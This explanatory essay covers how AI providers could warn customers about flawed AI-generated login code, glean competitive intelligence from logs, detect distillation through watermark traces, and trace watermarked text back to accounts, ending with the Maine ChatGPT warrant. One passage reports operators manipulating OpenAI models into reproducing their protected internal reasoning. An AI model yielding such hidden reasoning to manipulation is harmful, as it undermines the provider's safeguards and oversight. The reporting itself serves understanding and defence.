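Security researchers already have a procedure for warning people without helping attackers. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever maintains the software. The maintainer confirms the flaw, prepares a fix, and publishes it with an advisory, usually with a CVE number, so that users know to update. If several companies are involved, a coordinator can help them agree on a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives maintainers 90 days to release a fix.

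This procedure works well when one maintainer can issue a fix for everybody. The login check has up to 240 maintainers, who don't know one another and must each edit their own copy. Even after correcting its model, the provider cannot update the customers' code.

Secrecy is also harder to keep with so many recipients. If the provider writes to 100 customers, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the warning before the agreed date, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

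A CVE number would help less than usual. A flaw in shared code normally gets one CVE entry, but the same mistake in independently written products gets separate entries. Companies also check CVEs against lists of the packages and versions they have installed. A function pasted from a chat window has no package name or version, so it would not appear on these lists.

The 2018 disclosure of Zip Slip is a precedent from before AI coding tools. This flaw let a malicious archive overwrite files outside the folder where a program was unpacking it. It affected thousands of projects, partly because programmers had copied the same faulty code from one another. The security company Snyk privately contacted the maintainers of major libraries, then published the flaw with a list of affected and corrected libraries. Once a library had a fix, its users could update, but people who had pasted the faulty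 code into their own projects had to find it themselves.

Invented package names are easier to deal with than pasted login code, because registries control which names can be registered, while nobody has that kind of control over pasted code. Churilov told PyPI, the main registry for Python, and the security company Socket which names all five models had invented. Outsiders could register only 41 of the Python names, because PyPI's rules already blocked the rest. By blocking a name, a registry can protect the users of every model without knowing who they are.

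### Four ways to respond

A provider that cannot repair the copies itself has four main options.

| Response | Whom it helps | What attackers learn | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice | Customers whose accounts are still in the log | Little, unless a recipient leaks it | Older copies and customers with zero retention |
| Public advisory | Anyone who reads it, including rivals' customers | How the flaw works | People who do not follow security news |
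| Scanning tool | Anyone who runs it on their code | The pattern to look for | Copies that programmers have reorganised |
| Silent model fix | Future users | Little, although they can compare old and new outputs | Every copy already in use |

The provider can combine these measures. It would make sense to correct the model first, so that it doesn't keep producing flawed copies while the provider warns people about old ones. Kordonsky and colleagues suggest that providers test repeatedly for the flaws that a model associates with particular features, and add filters for sensitive code such as logins and payments. The provider could then write to the 100 identifiable accounts and, after perhaps two weeks, publish an advisory with a scanning tool. The delay gives those customers time to fix their code before the flaw is public, but it also leaves the owners of the other 200 live copies unaware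 that they are exposed.

A scanning tool has an advantage over a log search because customers can use it to check private code without sending that code to the provider. It will also find copies of the flaw that came from another model or from a person. But the tool will make mistakes. In the hand-checked sample described earlier, roughly a fifth or a quarter of the findings, depending on the scanner, were false positives. A tool for one specific flaw could be more accurate, but a programmer would still have to check each result.

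Correcting the model without telling anyone is the cheapest option and gives attackers the least help. It is hard to defend as the only response to a serious flaw, because the provider knows that its old outputs are unsafe and the customers using them do not. As part of the correction, the provider could make its coding agent point out the faulty function whenever it finds it in a customer's files. This requires no log and would reach even customers whose records had expired, as long as they still used the agent and asked it to work on the file containing the function.

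### The December 2026 cryptography statement

A recent case shows how providers can warn people in stages when a flaw affects systems that nobody controls centrally. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the problem lies in the mathematics and not in one company's software, no single company can issue a fix.

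The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the National Security Agency publicly advised a move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, the companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods, and Ma (2026) noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they were restricting access to the research.

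Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk.

The December weaknesses were existing flaws that the companies' models had found, not flaws in the companies' outputs, so the companies are in the same position as the researcher in the login case. An organisation can switch to a new cryptographic method without knowing what is wrong with the old one, so the companies could tell people to switch while keeping the attack secret. In the login case, the provider could send its customers a replacement function without an explanation, but anyone who compared the two versions would see the flaw.

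Staged disclosure also gives an advantage to those who know the details. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to the new methods from several years away to the first half of 2027, and will switch critical systems sooner. They can set priorities based on exactly which weaknesses they found, while most other organisations have to rely on the government's advice. This advantage may be acceptable to keep an attack out of the wrong hands, but it becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts.

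### Objections

A list of customers who received the flawed function would be useful to an attacker. An accident in Churilov's study tested a similar danger. On 30 April, a day after reporting the invented package names, Churilov published the list by mistake, and it stayed public until November. Someone registered one of the 104 names on the list, or about 1%. The rate was almost the same, 1.1%, for 2,178 names that had not leaked, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10%. A list of working websites with an open login would also tempt attackers much more than a list of unused names.

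This is a good reason not to publish the list, but the provider can instead write to each customer separately, mention only that customer's code, and delete the list afterwards. Saying nothing would not keep attackers away, because they may not need the list. They can submit empty codes to any login page they find, or predict a model's habits as Kordonsky and colleagues did, which cost about $420 in total.

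Warnings may also reach customers who aren't affected. In the invented example, 60 of the 100 recipients have no live copy. Each can check quickly, but customers would soon ignore a provider that wrote to them about every minor flaw its model repeated. The provider could reserve private notices for serious flaws and word them accurately. "Your site is vulnerable" may be false, whereas "Our model gave you this function on 3 May; please check whether you used it" is true even if the customer deleted the function that afternoon.

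The booking site could share the blame for missing the flaw in May and still need a warning in June, when the provider knows about the flaw and the site does not. Some people would place the responsibility on the deployer, who chose to use the code and could have reviewed it. Georgia Tech quotes Zhao's advice to check AI code as carefully as a junior developer's work, especially around logins, and Wang and colleagues found that AI-introduced defects last longer and spread further when review is shallow. But Zhao also told Infosecurity Magazine that teams that review code will not catch everything when a machine has written half of it. If the site ignored the warning, the provider would have a much better claim that the site was responsible for what happened next.

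Finally, a log search intrudes on customers, most of them unaffected by the flaw. To find 100 copies, the provider might have to search millions of private outputs, including unreleased products and trade secrets. It can reduce the intrusion by having software search for one function, letting staff see only the matches, and using the results only to send warnings. Customers who object on principle may still prefer a public advisory and a tool they can run themselves.

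The provider could let customers choose in advance whether to allow searches of their logs for serious flaws. This respects their wishes better than a search they never expected, but it gives no say to the hotel guests, who bear much of the risk and have no account with the provider. If a customer refuses the search, the provider can still publish an advisory, but the guests' safety then depends on whether someone at the booking site reads it.

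## What providers can learn about customers and rivals

A provider has to search through what its customers are building to find those who received the flawed login check. A similar search could reveal which customers are building hotel-booking sites and what they plan to add next. Competitive intelligence here means commercially useful knowledge like this that a company gets by recording or recognising its own outputs.

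A provider can see in its logs what customers ask for, often months before they release anything, but the logs cover only its own traffic. It can also run a detector on public pages, which misses everything private but shows where outputs have spread and who reuses them, including people who never had an account.

### Estimating market share

Suppose a provider wants to know how much of the AI text on law firms' websites comes from its model. It tests a large sample of this year's pages with a detector that catches 80% of its outputs and wrongly flags 1% of other pages. The detector flags 3.4% of the sample. After correcting for both kinds of error, the provider estimates that its outputs appear on about 3% of the pages. If a commercial detector that analyzes writing style suggests that 24% of the pages contain AI text from any source, the provider's outputs appear on roughly an eighth of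 those pages.

The provider could repeat this every quarter, by sector and by country. A rival could do the same for its own watermark but not for the provider's. The provider still can't divide the other seven-eighths among its rivals, and if it has signed the EU's code of practice, it also can't add the files that people submit to its detector.

A provider can misjudge its share if its detection rate changes over time. If law firms began to edit their drafts more heavily, the rate might fall from 80% to 60%. A provider that still assumed 80% would conclude that its share had fallen by about a quarter, when only the editing had changed.

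Public pages are also a poor guide to revenue, since law firms publish their blog posts but keep their contracts private. A provider's logs include this private work, but only for customers who buy directly, and they don't cover rivals' sales. A provider with both sources would know its own position in a sector better than any outsider could. Any provider with a watermark and a crawl could do the calculation, but that doesn't show that any of them does.

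### Spotting a customer's product early

Suppose a start-up uses a coding model to build appointment software for vets. The model's provider could learn more about the business, and sooner, than a competitor who studied the finished product. Before the launch, the start-up's prompts contain the list of features, the structure of the database and the approaches that failed. After the launch, if the product itself calls the model, even the provider's staff who cannot read the prompts can tell from the number of calls how fast the business is growing.

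Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a case in which the company could see what a rival was working on, though the accounts involved had broken Anthropic's terms. Anthropic noticed heavy traffic from the Chinese AI company MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. The requests concentrated on coding agents and tool use, and their timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

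Anthropic says it used this knowledge to defend its models. Using a law-abiding customer's records to copy that customer's product would be different, and is best treated as a possibility rather than something AI providers are known to have done. Providers do compete with their customers. Anthropic sells models to Cursor, which makes a code editor, and launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, in 2025. The launch alone is not evidence that Anthropic used Cursor's data, because anyone could see that programmers were paying for such tools. For the same reason, a customer would find it hard to tell if a provider had misused its data.

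### The trace a watermark leaves in another model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but many forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models. A provider that suspects a rival of distilling its model can look for evidence in the rival's model if it watermarked its outputs.

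Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) explained in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on text with a green-list watermark picks up a slight preference for the green tokens. The preference appears only after sequences that occurred in the marked training text, because each sequence has its own green list. If the provider ran its usual watermark test on the rival's outputs, most of the tokens would add only noise.

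The provider therefore gives the suspect model text of the kind its own model writes, and scores only the predictions that follow sequences common in its own marked text. It also scores far more tokens than usual. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and training has raised the share of green predictions from 25% to 25.5%. In 200 tokens, that adds one green token, while the standard deviation is about 6. In 225,000 tokens, it adds 1,125, while the standard deviation is 205, which gives a z-score of about 5.5.

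To test the method, the researchers used Llama-2-chat-7B, a small open model from Meta, to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. They mixed watermarked and unmarked pairs in different proportions and trained an older Llama model on each mixture. The table shows the share of marked training data at which they detected the trace. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if the model had not trained on marked text.

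| What the provider has | It can run the rival's model itself | It can only send the rival's model questions |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the outputs the rival trained on | 1% marked, p below 10⁻³⁰ | 1% marked, p below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| No such record | 5% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ | About 10% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ |

A provider that has kept the outputs it sent to a suspect's accounts can thus find a much fainter trace, even if the suspect trained on only a small share of them. When 5% of the training data was marked and the researchers could run the model themselves, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶ with only one in twenty of the recorded outputs used in training.

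The test would make innocent companies look guilty if it counted words their models repeated from the question. The provider puts marked text into its questions, and any model tends to repeat words from them, including green ones. When Sander and colleagues used questions alone to test a model that had never trained on marked text, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰. After they excluded the repeated words, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such a model.

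The strength of the trace also depends on the watermark's design. When the green list depended on one preceding token, the trace in a model trained entirely on marked text gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴. The p-value was 10⁻¹⁰ with two tokens and about 0.04 with four. SynthID-Text, the method behind Google's and Anthropic's text watermarks, uses the last four tokens, so its trace may be faint, although the researchers did not test it and a larger sample would make a trace easier to detect. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three watermarks carried over into distilled models far above the detection threshold. But that experiment involved feeding the trained model the texts it had learned from and reading its prediction at each position, which a provider could seldom do with a rival's model.

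A rival can weaken the trace but may struggle to remove it. When Sander and colleagues trained a suspect model again on human writing, the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. *Watermark Basins* (2026) introduces a test that needs only the rival's outputs. The test calculates how those outputs would change the weights of a separate, clean model, then checks whether the change is more like the one produced by text marked with the provider's real key than those produced by text marked with decoy keys. It still worked after compression, pruning and further training by reinforcement learning. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a stand-in model to choose a mark that a rival's model is likely to learn, because the provider cannot know the design of the rival's model in advance.

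Most such methods depend on a decision the provider made before the distillation began. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing tests often need a watermark in the original model's outputs. A company that intends to distil an OpenAI model has no reason to turn on the optional watermark in OpenAI's API. Anthropic announced its mark only in August 2026, after most of the distillation it has described. The mark would also be weaker in code, which several of the accused companies wanted most.

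Traces of a provider's watermark in a rival's model are good evidence that the provider's outputs were in the training data, but they don't show how the rival got them. The rival may have trained on web pages that contained watermarked outputs, or on answers from hired writers who had used the provider's chatbot. The traces are therefore not good evidence that the rival opened false accounts or broke a contract.

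### What providers have said about distillation

Account logs can show who sent the requests, but not whether anyone trained a model on the answers. Providers have based their public accusations mainly on this kind of evidence.

In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but gave no details. Outsiders had already noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. That was weak evidence of distillation, because the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and any model trained on web text might have learned to do the same.

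Anthropic published a much fuller account in February 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic identified the companies using IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests, and sometimes reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Anthropic did not mention testing the three companies' models in the announcement.

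These patterns still make it reasonable to infer that the outputs were used for training. One ordinary-looking prompt about data analysis proves nothing, but Anthropic received variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A company comparing models before a large purchase might also send many repetitive prompts, but it would have little reason to use thousands of false identities. The evidence against MiniMax is the strongest, because the traffic matched its published plans and it later released a new model.

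The reported numbers then grew quickly. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic had told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, made through 25,000 fake accounts that it tied to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* that by September the company was counting almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, and that it attributed 151 million of them, from May to July, to Alibaba. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

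OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal working that users do not normally see. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning and did not break into any stored conversations. OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

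US government agencies have supported the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Its details need some caution because the dates conflict. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for the V3 and R1 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list of models DeepSeek supposedly used includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, after R1 had come out in January.

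People also disagree about how serious the conduct is. Fudan University (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique in the industry and treats the American campaign against it as a technical dispute that has become political. This is a fair description of the technique, but it doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts.

Logs are least useful when the rival never opens an account. Martindale (2026) observed in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that providers may be able to stop direct querying but find it much harder to stop companies from buying other people's conversations. Each conversation would come from a real customer using the product normally. The only sign might then be a watermark's trace in the rival's finished model, and the provider would have to search for it without knowing which outputs the rival had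 bought.

Some countermeasures affect customers who have done nothing wrong. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to share data on suspicious activity with one another, and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the text is less useful for training. A research group with unusual but legitimate traffic could receive worse answers without knowing it, and one provider might learn from another which accounts were suspected. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities, and aims for safeguards that do not degrade the service for legitimate customers.

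### Keeping one's own outputs out of training data

A provider can also look for its watermark in the data it collects for its next model and leave out text that its own models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' outputs gradually lose the rarer features of the original data.

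The idea is older than chatbots. Google offers free and paid machine translation, so the web pages it collects to train its translation software may contain that software's own earlier mistakes. To address this, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) proposed a hidden mark in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction with an Application in Statistical Machine Translation*. When the software had several translations of similar quality, it would choose one whose hash fitted a pattern, so that Google could later recognise the text and leave it out of the training data.

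Mistakes matter less when filtering text than when accusing someone. Lowering the green-list test's z-score threshold from 4 to 2 would catch more short and edited passages. It would also mistakenly discard about 2% of unmarked text, which a company with billions of pages can spare.

Without this provider's key, competitors cannot filter out its outputs as accurately as it can, but its advantage is limited because other providers' outputs remain in the data. If, as in the earlier example, 24% of pages contain AI text and one provider accounts for a fifth of those, about 20% of the remaining pages would still contain AI text after it removed all of its own. A shared detector for training data would help all providers more than separate keys do, though it would end the advantage each gets from its own key.

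### What providers publish about usage

Providers have published some of what they learn from logs. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups with too few accounts or conversations and checks the rest for any remaining private information. In a study of a million conversations on Claude's consumer service, more than 10% were about web and mobile app development.

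Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with occupations and tasks. Its September 2025 report added business traffic from the API. About 44% of that traffic concerned computing or mathematics, and companies handed Claude a whole task in 77% of it. A rival could learn from this where demand is growing, so publishing it gives away part of the provider's advantage.

OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to analyze users' messages without any researcher reading them. It found that by mid-2025 more than 70% of consumer messages had nothing to do with work. The study left out business accounts, so it revealed little about what companies were building.

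Aggregation protects customers less from the provider than from readers of these reports, because the provider holds the underlying conversations until it deletes them and decides who may see them. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it said it also ran the system on some API traffic for safety investigations, restricted the results to authorised staff, and excluded certain customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic sets these limits itself, and outsiders cannot see whether its staff follow them.

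Requiring a minimum number of accounts may also be too weak a safeguard. If 50 accounts are building software for vets but one start-up produces 97% of the conversations, a report on the group would mostly describe that start-up. National statistical offices guard against this by withholding figures that one or two firms dominate, and a provider could apply the same rule to its internal reports.

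### Contracts and confidentiality

The first restraint on a provider is its contract with the customer. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 allowed the company to use a customer's inputs and outputs only to provide the service, obey the law and enforce its policies. A product team that read the start-up's prompts for ideas would have broken those terms. Providers often advertise more prominently a promise not to train models on customer content, but that promise alone would not prohibit this, because a person can copy an idea without training a model.

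Terms that protect inputs and outputs may not cover the facts around them, such as how many requests a customer sends, when, and to which model. A provider might see from its billing records alone that software for vets was its fastest-growing line of business. Under zero retention, the provider doesn't store the text, but it still has to count the tokens to charge for them.

Confidentiality law adds a remedy. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information qualifies as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. It is unlawful to use a trade secret in breach of a contractual limit, but independent discovery is lawful. The start-up's unreleased design could qualify, but features anyone can see after launch would not. The start-up's main difficulty would be proving misuse, because the provider holds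 the records of who opened which log and could say that its own team had the same idea.

### The Amazon precedent and Article 6(2)

Amazon's marketplace is the closest precedent. Amazon runs the marketplace for independent sellers and also sells its own goods there. In April 2020, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon employees had used sellers' data to develop the company's own products. One example involved a car-boot organiser from a small company called Fortem. Amazon had a policy against using data on individual sellers, but it treated a product's figures as aggregate if the product had at least two sellers. Fortem accounted for 99.95% of the organiser's sales in the period covered, and Amazon's resale of returned items made up the rest. Amazon said it prohibited the use of non-public data on individual sellers, and it opened an internal investigation.

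The European Commission began investigating Amazon in 2019 and took the preliminary view in 2020 that sellers' data flowed into the automated systems of Amazon's retail business. In December 2022 it accepted Amazon's binding promise not to use non-public seller data to compete with the sellers, and closed the case without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law. The case shows that an internal policy and an aggregation rule can both fail when the company that holds the data also competes with the people it came from. An AI provider may hold more revealing material than Amazon did, since prompts can contain a product's design as well as its sales. But a software company can usually change its model supplier more easily than a seller can leave Amazon.

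The EU turned this principle into a general rule in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that the Commission designates for particular services. Article 6(2) forbids a gatekeeper from competing with its business users by using non-public data that they or their customers generate on the designated service, or on services provided with or in support of it. The ban expressly includes aggregated data, so it would cover a report on all the makers of vets' software as well as a report on one of them. This makes the rule stricter than the safeguards in Clio.

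Whether the rule applies to an AI provider depends on which companies and services the Commission has designated. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counted seven gatekeepers and 23 services in April, none of them a cloud or generative AI service. Google, for example, is a gatekeeper for its search engine, YouTube and Android, among other services, but a developer who only calls its Gemini model through an API is not using any of those. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list.

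Cloud resellers may soon be in a different position. In June, the Commission reached the preliminary view that it should designate AWS and Microsoft's cloud service Azure as gatekeepers, even though neither met the Act's numerical thresholds (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, described a draft decision planned for November. The designation had still not been made on 6 December, and Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, cited a Reuters report that the EU would go ahead with it.

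A company has six months to comply after it is designated. AWS would then probably have to keep what it learns from a customer's use of Bedrock away from any team that competes with that customer, if Bedrock counts as part of the cloud service or as support for it. Article 6(2) would not protect the customer in this way if it bought the same Claude model directly from Anthropic.

The European Commission also plans to assess whether some AI services are virtual assistants, a category the Act already covers. Designating ChatGPT as a virtual assistant might protect companies that offer their services inside the chatbot. The designation might not help a company that builds a separate product with OpenAI's API, because that company's data would come from a different service.

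## From identifying the system to identifying the person

Some of a provider's customers publish without giving their names. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter about dangerous staffing levels and sends it anonymously to a newspaper, which prints it in full. If the provider's watermark is the same for every customer, a positive test for it shows only that the provider's model chose some of the words.

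The provider could trace that result to an account in three ways. It could give each account its own watermark key and check which key matches the letter, put an account number in the watermark, or search its log for the letter. With the third method, the provider could truthfully say that its watermark doesn't identify anyone, as Anthropic says of its own, and still find the nurse's account if it had kept the log.

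Even a watermark that doesn't identify the user can help someone find the author. Without it, a hospital manager looking for the author would not know which AI company to ask, or whether the author had used AI at all. A positive test identifies one company, and a court may be able to order that company to search its logs.

| How the provider finds the account | What it has to keep | What ends its ability to do so |
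|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each account | A list of keys and accounts | Deleting the list, or heavy rewriting of the text |
| An account number in the mark | The key, and a list of numbers and accounts | Deleting the list, or heavy rewriting of the text |
| A log search | The outputs, with account details | Deleting the log |

A list of keys or numbers contains no conversations and takes up little space. A provider could delete every chat after 30 days, as promised, and still keep the list for years. It could then no longer find the nurse's letter by searching its logs, but it could trace the letter for as long as it kept the list. It could trace a customer with a zero-retention contract in the same way.

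Outsiders would struggle to find out whether a provider was doing this. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), which examines common claims about a commercial text watermark, notes that the published family of methods embeds nothing about the user, but that nobody outside the company can see how it assigns keys.

### Putting an account number in the mark

Twenty bits can number about a million accounts, and 30 can number about a billion. *PURA* (2026) presents a multi-bit text watermark that could record the user who made the request, the time and the model version. One reason it gives for recording these details is that employees can misuse a model their company runs privately.

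Each digit needs its own evidence from the text, so short texts are harder to trace. *Look It Up* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly tested multi-bit marks on passages of about 200 tokens, while product reviews, comments and social media posts are usually shorter. Such marks should help to catch fake reviews, among other abuses, but the nurse's full-page letter would be easier to trace than a spammer's two-sentence review.

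A second risk is that someone other than the provider reads the number. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) warns that embedded user IDs can compromise privacy, and cites an attack that recovered part of the secret key of one watermarking scheme. An outsider who could read the nurse's number could tell, without knowing her name, that the same person had written the letter and, say, a series of posts on a health forum.

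### One key for each account

A watermark that carries no message can also identify the account that produced an output, as Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) showed in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They assigned a separate key to each of up to 16 simulated account holders and had them all generate outputs from the same prompts, so that choice of subject could not identify anyone. They tested nine text watermarks on the open model Qwen2.5-14B, including the green list and SynthID-Text, and three image watermarks on the image generator Stable Diffusion.

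Someone who holds all the keys can test an output with each one and pick the key with the highest score. The researchers accepted the match only if the score also passed that key's threshold, which they set so that 1% of outputs made with other keys would pass. With 16 keys and 100 test outputs per key, each of the twelve methods linked at least 96% of the outputs to the right account.

The researchers then tried to identify accounts without using any keys. They trained a classifier on outputs from known accounts and used it to predict which of the 16 accounts had produced new outputs. They did this only for the green list and for Tree-Ring, which hides a pattern in the random noise an image generator starts from.

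| | Green-list text | Tree-Ring images |
|---|---|---|
| Right account, with 4,000 known outputs per account | 73.0% | 91.0% |
| Guessing at random | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| No watermark, or one key for everybody | Near chance | Near chance |

The bottom row shows that the separate keys made the accounts recognisable. Each green list depends on the preceding token, so a separate key gives an account a slight but lasting preference for certain pairs of words. A classifier can learn this preference from enough examples.

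The number of examples the classifier needs matters a great deal for the nurse. With 100 known texts per account, it was right only 11.3% of the time. A columnist who published five pieces a week would take more than 15 years to produce 4,000, but a company that uses one account to write public replies to its customers might produce that many in a few weeks. For now, this kind of identification seems to threaten organisations more than individual writers.

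Aremu and colleagues also tried a narrower task, deciding whether a text came from one chosen account. The classifier recognised all 100 of that account's texts, but it also wrongly attributed 48 of 1,500 other texts (3.2%) to the account. Given 1,000 anonymous letters, one of them from the nurse's account, a classifier with the same error rates would flag hers and about 32 by other people.

The results have other limits. The researchers did not test whether outsiders could identify accounts after somebody had paraphrased the texts or edited the images. They also did not test identification with SynthID-Text, which looks back four tokens instead of one and so probably makes an account's patterns harder to learn. The image accounts differed in the shape and size of their hidden patterns as well as in a random seed, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The researchers also did not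 find any provider using its watermark for surveillance.

Aremu and colleagues consider the objection that a watermark adds nothing to providers' power, because providers already log every request. They answer that logs stay with the provider, while a watermark goes wherever the output goes. Their answer is most convincing when an authority obtains the keys and the list of accounts for a single investigation. If it keeps both and the accounts' keys don't change, it can test every text it later comes across without asking the provider again.

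### False matches among a million keys

A test that works with 16 accounts may fail with a million. If each key has a 1% chance of wrongly matching an unmarked text, and the keys are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 matches is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. With a million keys, about 10,000 would match a letter that the nurse had written entirely by herself. (Aremu and colleagues set their 1% rate on outputs made with other keys, so the rate for unmarked text could differ.) *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) proves that if the threshold stays the same, the chance of a false match approaches 100% as the number of keys grows.

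Taking only the best match does not solve this. In the earlier 200-token example, the right key scores about 4.2. Among a million wrong keys, around a dozen would score at least that high by chance, so the top match would usually be an innocent account. If the right key scored 8.4, the average in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment, it would easily rank first.

A provider can make false matches rarer by raising the threshold, but it then needs longer texts. To keep the overall chance of a false match at 1% with a million keys, each key's false-match rate must be about one in 100 million, which raises the threshold from about 2.3 to 5.6. If 65% of the tokens in marked prose are green, an average passage reaches the lower threshold after about 60 tokens and the higher one after about 350. With a billion keys, it would need about 500. Tracing therefore becomes harder as a service grows,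 but a provider could still identify the author of a long letter.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) tested this trade-off in a simulation. It generated 100 marked texts for each of 1,000 users, then added the keys of users who had written nothing. With 100,000 users and a threshold that only one unmarked text in a million would pass, the test traced half the marked texts to the right user and never named a wrong one. This result held only for texts that nobody had tampered with.

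Testing every key also takes a lot of computing, and users may try to confuse the test by combining their outputs. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) defines a multi-user watermark with a tracing function that takes a text and returns the users whose outputs went into it, or an empty list. If a group up to a set size combines its outputs, a collusion-resistant scheme must almost always name at least one member. This helps investigators trace users who try to evade detection, but it also means that two colleagues who write an anonymous letter together could not rely on mixing their drafts to protect them both.

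### The Maine warrant

The best-known case of police tracing a chatbot's output to an account involved no watermark. Agents of Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, had been looking since 2019 for the person running a group of dark-web sites that carried child sexual abuse material. According to heise online's *Precedent*, the group had at least 15 sites and at least 300,000 users. In chats with an undercover agent, the suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and pasted in some harmless examples. One prompt was about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Another exchange had produced a poem in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A."

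The agents used these exchanges to obtain a warrant for the account behind them. Brewster's *USA* (2025), based on court records unsealed in Maine that October, called it the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

The suspect's own remarks, rather than the warrant, seem to have identified him. He had told the agent about living in Germany for seven years and undergoing medical checks, and heise online reports that such details were enough to identify a 36-year-old man who had worked at a US air base there. Accounts conflict on what the agents wanted from OpenAI. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* says they did not ask for identifying information because they already believed they knew who he was. But Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, quotes the original *Forbes*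 report as saying that the warrant covered names, addresses, payment data and the user's other conversations.

Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* accepts that the warrant was properly limited. It concerned one user whom the agents had good reason to suspect, and it asked for the account that had entered one particular prompt and received two particular long responses. Anyone else's account was very unlikely to fit. By contrast, a demand to identify everyone who had searched for a street address might catch an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and somebody delivering pizza.

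Pfefferkorn worries that later "reverse prompt warrants", which police would use to identify the user behind a known prompt or output, will be broader. For example, suppose police investigating a theft from the booking site's customers find the login function and demand the names of all the accounts that received it. The provider would find about 100 in its log, nearly all belonging to programmers who had nothing to do with the theft, and the thief might never have used the model.

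She asks whether OpenAI would resist a warrant based on prompts about protests, abortion or immigration status. Its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires officials to give enough information to "unambiguously identify" the account. A unique poem might meet that test, but a common question would not.

### What American law protects

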